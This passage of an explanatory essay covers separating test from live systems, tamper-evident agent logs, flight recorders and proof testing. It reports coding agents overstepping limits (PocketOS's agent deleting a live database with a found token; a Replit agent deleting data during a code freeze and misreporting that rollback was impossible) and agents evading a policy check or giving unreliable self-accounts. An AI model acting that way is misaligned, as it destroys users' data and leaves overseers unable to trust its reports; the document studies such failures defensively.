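In a factory or waterworks, engineers also have to separate the computers that run physical equipment (operational technology) from the office network. Under the IEC 62443 standards for industrial control system security, operators divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs. All traffic between zones goes through a conduit, a known connection where the operator can control what passes.

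A waterworks might put its pumps and their controllers in one zone, the control room in another, and the office computers in a third. It can add a buffer zone between the control room and the office, with a server that holds copies of the plant's readings. Office staff read the copies and never connect to the controllers. Emergency shutdown equipment belongs in its own zone, so that a fault or an intruder in the ordinary control system can't disable it.

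Some operators go further and allow data to travel in only one direction. A data diode does this with a light source on the plant side, a sensor on the office side and no fibre running back. Readings can leave the plant, but no command can enter through the device, whatever software an attacker controls. The diode resembles an interlock more than a permission because it doesn't depend on settings that somebody might change.

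One-way links are inconvenient because ordinary network programs wait for the receiver to confirm each delivery. The operator needs special software on both sides, and the sender can't confirm that a reading arrived. Software updates also have to reach the plant some other way, and if staff carry them in on USB drives, malicious software can get in on the drives too. Investigators generally believe that Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, entered an isolated network on a USB drive.

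How useful a one-way link is for AI depends on what the model does. A model that predicts when a pump will wear out needs only readings from the plant, and its warnings go to an engineer. If a prediction is wrong, she may inspect a pump unnecessarily or miss a worn part, but the model can't open a valve. A model that adjusts the chlorine dose itself needs a path back into the plant. The operator has to limit that path, for example with a controller that accepts only doses within a fixed range and an independent shutdown that the model can't reach.

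Governments have begun to advise operators on such decisions. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The risks it lists include models that drift away from the process they describe and AI that bypasses safety processes. According to the summary in NCSC New Zealand's *Joint Guidance*, operators should fit AI into their existing security frameworks, test models continuously, keep oversight mechanisms in place and include AI in their incident response plans. The guidance gives a plant's owner grounds to ask a supplier why a model needs to send anything back into the plant, but it is voluntary, so the supplier doesn't have to remove that connection.

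### Keeping test data out of training

When developers build an AI model, a leak from testing into development can be as harmful as one from testing into live use. Suppose a drug maker trains a model to find cracked glass vials in photographs. If some of the test photographs were also in the training set, the model may recognise them instead of detecting cracks, and its test score will be too high. Splitting the photographs at random doesn't prevent this if the camera took ten pictures of each vial, because nearly identical pictures will end up in both sets. The developers have to keep all the photographs of a vial, or better still of a whole production batch, in the same set.

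The European Union has drafted rules on this for medicine manufacture, as Annex 22 to its guide to good manufacturing practice. The guide's authors want test data to be independent of training data, and they extend the separation to people, so that staff who have had access to the test data don't also train the same model. The draft covers the selection, training and validation of models as well, according to the trade publisher's summary *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?*

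None of this is binding yet. The public consultation ran from July to October 2025. In February 2026, the European Medicines Agency had about 1,300 comments to deal with and expected to publish the final document by the end of the year, according to its notes of an industry meeting (EMA, 2026). GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency was reassessing the draft's position that generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical manufacturing tasks, and that it held a workshop on the annex on 30 June and 1 July. No text had been adopted when IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) appeared in August. SciLife points out that the agency's target for the last quarter of 2026 is only to give the European Commission a final text, and the rules would take effect some time after that.

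### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and keeps its data with Railway, a cloud provider. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was supposed to be doing routine work in a test environment.

ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports the founder Jer Crane's account. The agent hit a credential mismatch and decided on its own to fix it by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It found a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands, and used it to delete the volume. Crane said PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes.

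When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. But the guess would have been harmless if the token had worked only in staging.

Railway did let customers limit a token to one project, or even to one environment within it, as Abdelwahab writes for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token on the developer's machine was of the broadest kind, valid for everything in the account, so PocketOS's separately named environments did not restrict what it could access. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which kind to choose, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

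The backups were the other weakness. Railway's documentation had warned since at least February 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Months before the deletion, a customer, tlonny, described the danger in a Railway forum post, *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. Tlonny often wiped test volumes and worried about accidentally wiping the live one and losing its backups too.

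Crane at first believed all his backups were lost. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full. Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case of a disaster such as a fire. Crane evidently didn't know he could count on those copies, so PocketOS couldn't include them in a recovery plan.

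In the week of the incident, Railway changed its API so that customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours, as they already could on its website. Deletions through the API had previously taken effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced the change on 1 May. Railway now delays the deletion of the backups as well.

The delay applies whatever the agent believes, but it helps only if somebody notices the deletion before the delay ends. A volume deleted at six on Friday evening would be permanently lost at six on Sunday evening, 14 hours before the staff of the online shop in the earlier example came back to work. Railway's documentation still said in August that backups don't protect against deleting the volume, and recommended that customers export separate copies.

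Abdelwahab also recommends a newer connection for agents, with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and access only to the projects the customer selects. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because the agent could still misuse the tools it has. If an old account-wide token is stored in a file, the agent can also use that instead of the new connection, as the agent at PocketOS did.

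PocketOS was not an isolated case. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) cites a Replit agent that deleted a live database during a freeze on code changes. The paper also reports 547 confirmed safety failures during ordinary use, drawn from public problem reports about AI coding tools. Of these, 170 involved data loss, and the paper rates 326 as high or critical in severity. More than 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing or during setup and configuration. These counts don't measure how often agents fail, because people seldom file a report when a task goes well.

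### Finding what two environments share

Most of these failures involved something shared between environments that were meant to be separate. Engineers can look for shared components before they cause an accident. The table lists the usual ones, with a check for each.

| Shared component | How it defeats the separation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A token from the test environment also works on live systems | Collect every credential an agent could find there and try each on the live system with a harmless read request |
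| Network | A program in the test environment can connect to live servers | Try to open a connection from a test machine to each live address |
| Names and identifiers | A command meant for one database reaches another | Send a live identifier with a test credential to a replica and confirm that it refuses |
| Storage and backups | One deletion removes the data and the copies | Find out who can delete each backup, then restore one without using any live credential |
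| Test equipment | A tool or wire stays attached after the test | Have a second person compare the live system with its drawings before it returns to service |
| Message formats | Live equipment accepts a test message as real | Send a marked test message to a replica and confirm that it rejects it |
| Old code and settings | A server behaves like an earlier version | Compare fingerprints of the code and settings on every server |
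| People and release tools | One person or account can change every environment | Look through recent releases for any that a single account wrote, approved and installed |

Backups deserve the most care because they are often the last layer. Suppose a company loses its live database to a deletion once in 100 years, and one restoration in 100 fails for unrelated reasons. If the two failures are independent, the company loses the data permanently once in 10,000 years. If one deletion in ten also reaches the backups, the chance that restoration fails after a deletion rises from 1% to about 10.9%, and permanent loss happens about once in 900 years. If every deletion reaches the backups, permanent loss happens once in 100 years, the same as with no backups.

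A restoration test can miss this kind of sharing. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a recovery procedure can pass its test while depending on credentials whose theft would also destroy the means of recovery. In a better drill, staff first revoke all the credentials that the live system and its agents hold, then try to restore the data on new equipment from a copy in an account that none of those credentials can open. If they need one of the revoked credentials, the live system and the recovery process share a dependency.

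Engineers have to repeat these checks when either side changes. Waterloo's test desk would have passed when testers first connected it in August 2016, but failed after the work of June 2017. Companies that use agents may need to check more often, because an agent can create a token, copy a settings file or connect two services during an ordinary task, without anyone deciding that the environments should share them. An automatic search for live credentials in the test environment can run every night. It would probably have found the token at PocketOS if it had also covered the developers' own machines.

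## Recording consequential actions

A nightly search for stray credentials will miss some. If an agent finds one of these, people will need to know what it did with the credential, which requires a record made at the time. Aviation has long experience of preserving such records through accidents.

### What a flight recorder keeps

An airliner carries two recorders, usually near the tail, which tends to be damaged least in a crash. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, heading and the positions of the controls. American rules require at least 88 kinds of measurement on airliners built since August 2002. The recorder samples quantities more often if they can change quickly. It stores altitude once a second but vertical acceleration eight times a second, because the jolt of a hard landing lasts only a moment.

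The cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's conversation, radio calls and other cockpit sounds, so it captures some things that nobody thought to measure. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that investigators can work out engine speed from the noise, and can hear stall warnings and the landing gear moving.

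The memory chips sit inside a small armoured and insulated capsule. It has to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, and the pressure 6,000 metres under the sea. A beacon helps searchers find it underwater.

Both recorders work in a loop, so new data replace the oldest once the memory is full. Voice recorders held 30 minutes when they came into use in 1966, and American rules later required two hours. Flight data recorders must hold 25 hours.

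Pilots accept being recorded at work partly because the law limits who may use the recordings. American investigators may publish a transcript but not the audio, and the FAA may not use a recording to fine a pilot or take away a licence. But the FAA has no control over what an airline does with a recording once the airline gets the recorder back. When the FAA proposed longer recordings, 37 commenters, including pilots' unions, raised privacy concerns. Some warned that crews would speak less freely, which could cause accidents. The FAA replied that nobody had ever reported it for misusing a recording, but this didn't address concerns about how employers might use them.

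### Alaska Airlines 1282

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 climbing away from Portland, Oregon, with 177 people on board. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening meant for an extra emergency exit. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries.

The NTSB, the agency that investigates American air accidents, found the voice recorder undamaged. But the audio began about 1 hour and 20 minutes after the blowout, because the recorder had kept running on the parked aircraft and recorded over the flight. The airline instructed crews in its manual to pull the recorders' circuit breakers as soon as the aircraft was secure. Nobody did, and the audio was gone by the time maintenance staff arrived. The flight data recorder still held 68 hours of measurements.

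Investigators knew how the aircraft had moved but couldn't hear how the pilots had coped. This mattered because the pilots had trouble communicating. When they took off their oxygen masks, they didn't complete the steps to switch back to their headset microphones, and the noise kept them from hearing each other until they put the masks back on.

According to the FAA, the NTSB listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which a cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the audio, and at least 14 more followed. In one of the events on the NTSB's list, in 2017, an Air Canada crew in San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft. The recorder overwrote the audio before the airline's managers understood how serious the event had been.

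The main remedy is a longer recording loop. Europe has required 25 hours of recording on large aircraft built since January 2021, in line with an international standard. In the United States, the requirement applies to airliners built since 16 May 2025. The FAA's August 2026 notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, gives existing airliners until 16 May 2030 to comply. For a new aircraft, the longer recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than the old one. Replacing the recorder in an existing aircraft costs around $25,000.

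A recorder with 25 hours of memory would have kept the Portland audio until the following evening, but someone would still have had to stop it by then. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* therefore also recommends procedures for both pilots and ground staff to preserve recordings. The FAA then issued a safety alert on preserving recordings, as Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*.

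A second missing record helped cause the accident. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to open the door plug during repairs. Boeing's procedure called for a removal record, which would have led to an inspection after the plug was closed. According to the NTSB, nobody created the record, so no inspection took place and the aircraft left the factory with the plug wrongly installed.

No one had created a removal record, so better storage would not have helped. The NTSB recommended clearer instructions and recurrent training on when workers need to create one. It also wants Boeing to finish a design change that ensures a plug is fully closed after someone has opened it, which should work even if the paperwork is missing.

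### Jeju Air 2216

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 landed on its belly at Muan airport in South Korea, ran off the runway and exploded against an embankment, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. The transport ministry said both flight recorders had stopped about four minutes before the crash (TRT World, *South Korean crashed jet's black boxes stop recording before impact*). The ministry did not give a cause at the time, but the most likely explanation is a loss of power, because both recorders run on the aircraft's electrical supply.

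Sing Tao Headline's *济州航空空难* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes interim findings obtained by a Korean lawmaker's office. At about 8.58 a.m. the first officer called out birds below. Several seconds later the crew announced they would abandon the landing, and six seconds after that the recorder picked up the sound of the aircraft hitting the flock. The crew reported severe damage, then switched to an emergency manual mode and began to shut down one engine. The recording ends at about this point.

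News reports had suggested that the pilots shut down the less damaged engine. According to the interim findings, the left engine stopped 11 seconds after the pilots announced the shutdown, and the other ran until impact. But there is no recording of what the pilots said to each other in the last four minutes, when they decided how to land. The leak also gives some support to the pilots' unions, since words spoken in the cockpit reached newspapers through a politician.

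The useful protection here is a separate power source, since a longer recording loop would have made no difference. American rules have required one on new airliners since April 2010, but the Jeju aircraft dated from 2009. The backup keeps the voice recorder and cockpit microphone running for about ten minutes after all other power fails. The rule doesn't cover a separate flight data recorder, so even a newer aircraft could stop recording flight data while still recording sound. The FAA's 2026 rule lengthens recordings but doesn't require backup power on older aircraft.

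### Audit trails in medicine manufacture

Drug makers need records that staff cannot change without leaving a trace. Suppose a batch of tablets must contain between 95% and 105% of the labelled dose. A laboratory analyst measures 94.1%, adjusts how the software reads the signal, and gets 95.3%. She may have corrected a real error, or she may have adjusted the settings until the batch passed. If the software keeps only the second result, nobody can tell from the record that the result changed.

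Since 1997, the American rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, have required software to record automatically who created, changed or deleted an entry and when. A change must not hide the earlier value. Companies must keep this audit trail for as long as the record it belongs to, which for a batch of medicine is generally at least a year after the expiry date. Under the European equivalent, Annex 11, companies should also record the reason for each change and review the trail regularly, although they can decide from a risk assessment where they need a trail. A stricter draft of Annex 11 went out for consultation in July 2025, together with the draft Annex 22 on AI.

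American guidance recommends that reviewers examine changes to critical data before approving the record. Reviewers can then use the audit trail to stop a bad batch from reaching patients, whereas investigators open a flight recorder only after something has gone wrong.

People can still get round an audit trail. If five analysts share one login, the trail doesn't show which of them acted. An administrator who can switch the trail off can make unrecorded changes, so companies should not give that right to anyone with a stake in the results. An analyst can also run a test on an unconnected instrument and throw away the result, leaving no record in the trail.

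### What an agent's log must hold

The online shop from earlier, whose agent pays refunds, needs an entry for every refund that someone can understand months later without asking the agent. For the broken €38 kettle, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | What people can't determine without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Refund agent, copy 3, with its model and software versions | Which program to suspend or repair |
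| Authority | Ticket for one refund on order 501, up to €38, for ten minutes | Whether the agent was allowed to pay |
| Instruction | The customer's message and the shop's refund rules, version 12 | Whether anyone had asked for this |
| Tool call and arguments | Refund €38 on order 501 to the original card | What the agent tried to do |
| Result | Accepted by the payment service, with its reference number | Whether the money moved |
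| Approval | None needed below €50 | Who agreed, and what they had in front of them |
| Time | 14:03:07, entry 5,212 | The order of events |

The entry should identify the credential without containing it, because anyone who can read the log could use a credential stored there. The log also has to include refused and failed attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, April 2026) gives the example of an agent that drafts an email, which a policy check blocks. The agent then rewrites the email, and a person approves the new version. If the log holds only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or found a way round them.

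They list five properties a log needs before anyone can reach a defensible verdict about an agent:

- Action recoverability means that every relevant action is in the log with enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry that notes a database query but leaves out the query fails this test.
- Lifecycle coverage means that the log includes retries, approvals and handovers between agents.
- Policy checkability means that a program can decide from the log whether the agent obeyed a rule.
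- Responsibility attribution means that an auditor can trace an action back through every agent and tool to whoever started it.
- Evidence integrity means that nobody can change the log without being noticed.

Whether anyone can check that an agent followed policy depends more on which fields the log records than on how many entries it contains. If the shop requires approval above €50 but its log has no approval field, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many entries it has. Before the agent starts, the shop has to go through its rules and make sure the log has the fields needed to check each one.

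Companies seem to find responsibility the hardest property to record. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. When one agent passes work to another, both may log their own valid credentials without recording whose request they were serving. Digital signatures can prove that the holder of a key passed on authority, but not that a person understood what the agent would do with it. For example, a manager who approves the task "clear the complaints backlog" has not thereby agreed to each refund the agent issues.

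### Showing that someone changed an entry

An attacker who takes over an agent's computer, or an employee with something to hide, may edit the log. Hash-chaining makes such edits detectable by storing in each entry a short fingerprint of the entry before it. A hash function computes this fingerprint from text of any length.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy version is enough to follow the steps. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the refund in euros and keeps the last two digits. The first entry uses 00 as the previous fingerprint.

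| Entry | Refund | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €38 | 00 | 0 × 7 + 38 = 38 | 38 |
| 2 | €45 | 38 | 38 × 7 + 45 = 311 | 11 |
| 3 | €20 | 11 | 11 × 7 + 20 = 97 | 97 |

Suppose someone changes the second refund from €45 to €15. Its fingerprint becomes 81, because 38 × 7 + 15 = 281. Entry 3 still lists 11 as the previous fingerprint, so a program that recalculates the chain finds the mismatch.

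If the forger controls the whole log, he can also repair entry 3, which makes the log consistent again but changes the last fingerprint from 97 to 87. The shop can catch this only if it has sent the 97 somewhere he can't reach, such as its accountant's computer. Another weakness of the toy function is that it gives entry 2 the same fingerprint whether the refund is €45 or €145. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

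Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built a recorder on this principle in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026). They altered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and the chain alone exposed nine of the changes. It missed the change to the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. When the recorder also sealed every 100 entries with a joint fingerprint, it caught all ten.

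A dishonest operator could also keep two complete logs and show a different one to each party in a dispute. To prevent this, the recorder publishes the joint fingerprints on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on one of the cheaper networks. They acknowledge that a company auditing only itself doesn't need a blockchain and can use storage that prevents overwriting.

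An unbroken chain proves that nobody has changed the entries since the recorder wrote them, but it doesn't prove that the log is complete or true. The recorder logs only the actions that pass through it. The agent at PocketOS, for example, sent its delete command straight to the cloud provider. A recorder attached only to the agent's approved database tools would have had no entry for that command, and its chain would still have been unbroken. Boeing's missing removal record was the same kind of gap. An attacker who controls the machine can also write false entries from then on without breaking the chain.

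To find missing entries, the shop needs a second record from a different source. If the payment service lists 21 refunds for an hour in which the agent's log has 20, one refund went unlogged. The comparison takes little computation and can run every few minutes, but it works only for actions that are also recorded by a system the agent doesn't control.

### What recording costs

Checking and recording each action adds little delay. Nian and colleagues measured the delay from Aegis, a program that intercepts each of an agent's tool calls, checks it against the company's rules, and adds a signed record of the decision to a chain. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Users wouldn't notice this, because a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

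Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a fixed set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Because the attacks were prepared in advance, the result doesn't show how well Aegis would work against an attacker who adapts to it. Aegis records which agent made a call but not the whole chain of requests behind it, so it can only partly trace responsibility.

Bindschaedler and colleagues extend the comparison with aviation by building a recorder whose entries each have eight parts: the proposed action, the policy check, the human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the version of the code, and the agent that delegated the work. Writing an entry took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an ordinary log, plus roughly 30 milliseconds whenever the recorder signed a batch. Most of the tests used simulated work, and only 38 events came from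 a real coding agent.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In one simulated attack, a text search for the safety check that mattered returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, so investigators of a real incident should expect less precise results.

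Reconstructing events without a log is much less reliable. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing so that an auditor can later identify which agent wrote which passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in the main tests. When all the agents' identifiers were removed, it attributed 21.5% to 24.5% correctly, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. Even perfect attribution would not show which commands ran.

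### Asking the agent afterwards

People often ask an agent what it did and why, as the founder of PocketOS did. The answer can give an investigator ideas, but it isn't a record, because the model generates it from whatever text is in its context at that moment. If the software has shortened the earlier conversation to save space, or another copy of the model answers, the events may be missing from that text, and the model can still produce a fluent account of them.

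A complete transcript helps establish what happened, but not why. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the one. It had apparently learned to explain addition from human explanations, separately from learning to add.

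An agent can also be wrong about facts. After Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025, it told the user that he couldn't roll the deletion back, but he tried and the rollback worked. A model may also give a misleading answer because it was trained to seem helpful or because it is concealing something.

Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore take the result of an action from the tool's response rather than the agent's description. At the shop, the entry would contain the payment service's confirmation, regardless of what the agent told the customer. They also leave out the reasoning that models write while they work, because its form varies between models, it can contain private information, and some suppliers' contracts may forbid storing it. Other developers keep it. Reasoning written before an action is better evidence than an explanation requested a week later, and it may reveal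 a bad plan in time to stop it. But it has to go in a separate field so that nobody mistakes the agent's plans for a record of its actions.

### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise dangerous situations, follow a system's performance after its release, and monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. The Act doesn't require hash-chaining or any other protection against tampering.

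Articles 19 and 26 require both the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to systems used in listed sensitive fields, including recruitment, education and credit scoring. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026. The duties would apply from 2 December 2027 in those fields and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

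Many agents will never come under these articles. Surapani and colleagues point out that even in a listed field, a system that performs only a narrow procedural task may be exempt, unless it profiles people. An agent that ranks job applicants would almost certainly count as high-risk, while one that tidies a company's code would not, even though it might delete the company's database. The Act classifies systems by purpose, so a company can't rely on it to decide which agents need a log.

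Six months may also be too short. An applicant who first suspects discrimination eight months after a rejection could find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log. An employer that expects such disputes has a reason to keep its logs longer, but data protection law discourages it from keeping personal data it no longer needs.

### Privacy and volume

A complete log of the clinics' booking agent would show which patients see a cancer specialist. Thieves would find all of this information in one place, and a curious employee could browse it. Surapani and colleagues call the tension between a log's usefulness and its danger intrinsic, because investigators often need the same details that create the risk.

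A company can reduce the danger by storing the chain of fingerprints separately from the content. In the system from Bindschaedler and colleagues, every event has its own encryption key, so an auditor investigating three events out of 1,000 gets only three keys. The auditor can still use the chain to verify that those three entries are unaltered. An auditor who obtains the key for a whole batch, for example through a court order, can read everything in that batch. The company can also destroy the keys to old content, which makes the content unreadable but leaves the chain intact. Whether this counts as deletion under European law depends on the circumstances.

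Storage is cheap by comparison. Bindschaedler and colleagues used 512-byte entries in their tests. At that size, the log of an agent that takes a million actions a day would reach about 94 gigabytes in six months. If each entry also kept 20 kilobytes of text the agent had read, the log would reach about 3.7 terabytes, which fits on a single disk.

People's time is much scarcer. Suppose ten of those million daily actions are harmful, and a program monitoring the log flags nine of them. If it also flags 1.2% of the harmless ones, the rate at which Aegis wrongly stopped calls, it raises about 12,000 false alarms a day. Spending a minute on each would take 200 hours, and only about one alarm in 1,300 would be real. The company would have to reserve alarms for a few actions with severe results and for the clearest warning signs.

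### From a record to a response

Recording, alerting and stopping are separate steps. At the shop, the log records each refund, a program alerts the duty manager after ten refunds to the same card, and the payment service stops the eleventh. Each step can work while the next one fails. Knight Capital's computers emailed staff about the fault, but nobody acted on the messages. AI developers have the same difficulty, as missed warnings at OpenAI and late detection in the UK AI Security Institute's tests show.

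Which of the three is useful depends on how much time there is to respond. If the booking agent misfiles one appointment an hour, a weekly log review may be enough. If it can send 500 wrong text messages in ten minutes, an alert helps only if someone can suspend the agent within a minute or two. A deletion like the one at PocketOS happens too quickly for anyone to respond, so it needs a limit or a delay instead of an alert.

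A log can also block unrecorded actions. If an agent's software writes an entry after each action, a crash can leave an action with no entry, much as the Jeju Air recorders stopped when investigators most needed them. The shop can instead log the agent's request first, on a separate machine that the agent can't alter, and have the payment service pay only after the log confirms the entry. The result is then logged as a second entry, so a request with no result shows that something failed in between. An alert can also suspend the deletion of old entries automatically, so that they aren't lost because someone forgets to save them, as the Alaska crew did.

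The disadvantage is that work stops when the log fails. This is acceptable for refunds, since a customer can wait an hour for €38. But for an agent that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks, a sudden halt could also be dangerous, so the controller would need to fall back on a fixed safe dose until the log works again.

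## Testing under the conditions of real use

The waterworks' fallback to a fixed safe dose is useful only if it works when the log fails. Such a device may sit idle for years, and if it breaks during that time, nobody notices because it hasn't been needed. Engineers therefore operate such devices from time to time in what they call a proof test.

### What a proof test is worth

Suppose an automatic shutdown system fails dangerously, and without any sign, 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. Staff test it once a year and repair it immediately if it has failed. A failure can happen at any point in the year, so on average the system has been out of action for six months when the test finds it. The average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is therefore the failure rate multiplied by half the time between tests:

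PFD = 0.002 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.001

In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen list the assumptions behind this formula: the test conditions are identical to those of a real demand, the test reveals every hidden failure and introduces no new ones, and repairs leave the equipment as good as new. They consider these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough to the truth. The assumption that testing introduces no new failures did not hold for the high-level switch at Buncefield, which a test could leave disabled.

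To allow for an imperfect test, engineers divide the failures into those the test can find and those it can't. The share it can find is the test's coverage. The remaining failures stay hidden until a real demand exposes them or somebody overhauls or replaces the system. If the coverage is 90% and the system stays in service for 20 years without an overhaul, the calculation becomes:

Failures the test finds: 0.9 × 0.002 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.0009

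Failures the test misses: 0.1 × 0.002 × 20 ÷ 2 = 0.0020

Average PFD: 0.0009 + 0.0020 = 0.0029

The test misses only one failure in ten, but the system is almost three times as likely to fail when needed. More tests of the same kind help surprisingly little:

| Time between tests | Coverage | Average PFD over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 100% | 0.0010 |
| One year | 99% | 0.0012 |
| One month | 90% | 0.0021 |
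| One year | 90% | 0.0029 |
| One year | 50% | 0.0105 |

Testing every month instead of every year takes twelve times the work and leaves the PFD at more than twice the ideal figure. A better yearly test that finds 99% of failures comes close to the ideal. If the test found only 50% of failures, the same equipment would qualify only as a level 1 system, although a perfect test would put it on the border between levels 2 and 3.

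HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* works through a shutdown valve with made-up figures. Fully closing the valve stops the plant, so staff do it only every four years, which gives a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.032. They can also move the valve partway every three months without stopping the plant. This partial test shows whether the valve is stuck but not whether it would close tightly, and adding it reduces the PFD to 0.015. Even if staff moved the valve every hour, the PFD would not fall below 0.014, because failures that only a full closure can reveal could still go undetected for up to four years.

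Engineers often have good reasons for an incomplete test. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* mentions canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, which a test would use up, and checks that would expose workers to toxic or flammable materials. Sometimes the test method cannot reveal every kind of failure. HSE wants companies to test a system from end to end at suitable intervals, and to test it under the conditions expected when it has to act. If testing under those conditions is too dangerous, the company should explain how it will find the failures that appear only then.

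A valve whose spring has become too weak to close it against a full flow of petrol will still close every time technicians test it with the pipe empty. Twenty years of these tests could not reveal the weak spring, though the passes would look like strong evidence. An unrealistic test has no coverage for failures that depend on the missing condition, and nobody can work out the size of that gap from the test results. Rausand and Lundteigen warn that a perfect formula can't make up for an unrealistic estimate of coverage.

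### Ariane 5's guidance unit

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 30 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the accident to a guidance unit that had worked well on the older Ariane 4.

The unit measured the rocket's position and movement and passed the results to the main computer. Part of its software aligned the sensors before launch and had no purpose after liftoff. It still ran for about 40 seconds of flight because this had allowed Ariane 4 crews to restart a countdown quickly after a late halt, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

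This software calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, then converted it to a format that can't hold numbers above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value stayed well below that limit for the first 40 seconds of flight, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. The value exceeded the limit, and the unit shut itself down as its specification required. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

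The supplier had rigorously tested the unit under environmental conditions harsher than Ariane 5 was expected to face, but nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and flight path. The project's partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification, so a supplier testing against that specification had no reason to try it. Engineers could have run such a test on the ground by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation. The Board concluded that this would have exposed the fault.

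Engineers had a second chance when they simulated complete flights with much of the real equipment connected. They had originally planned to include the guidance units but decided in 1992 to replace them with software models. The units were considered already qualified, the test signals were not precise enough, a model made it easier to simulate breakdowns, and the simulator ran on a slower cycle than the units. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the engineers should have accepted less precision in order to test the whole system. The flight simulations therefore used the right trajectory without the real unit, and the unit's own tests did not use that trajectory.

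After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software on a computer with the trajectory of the actual flight, and it failed in the same way. The Board recommended that future tests use as much real equipment as technically feasible, with realistic input data, and that test requirements include the trajectory.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

The engineers who tested Ariane 5 left out a condition because they thought it didn't matter, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately exploited the difference between test conditions and real use.

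American regulators measure a new car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. This makes results comparable between manufacturers, but it also makes the test easy to recognise. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Steering position can reveal a test because the wheels turn at motorway speed on the rollers while nobody steers.

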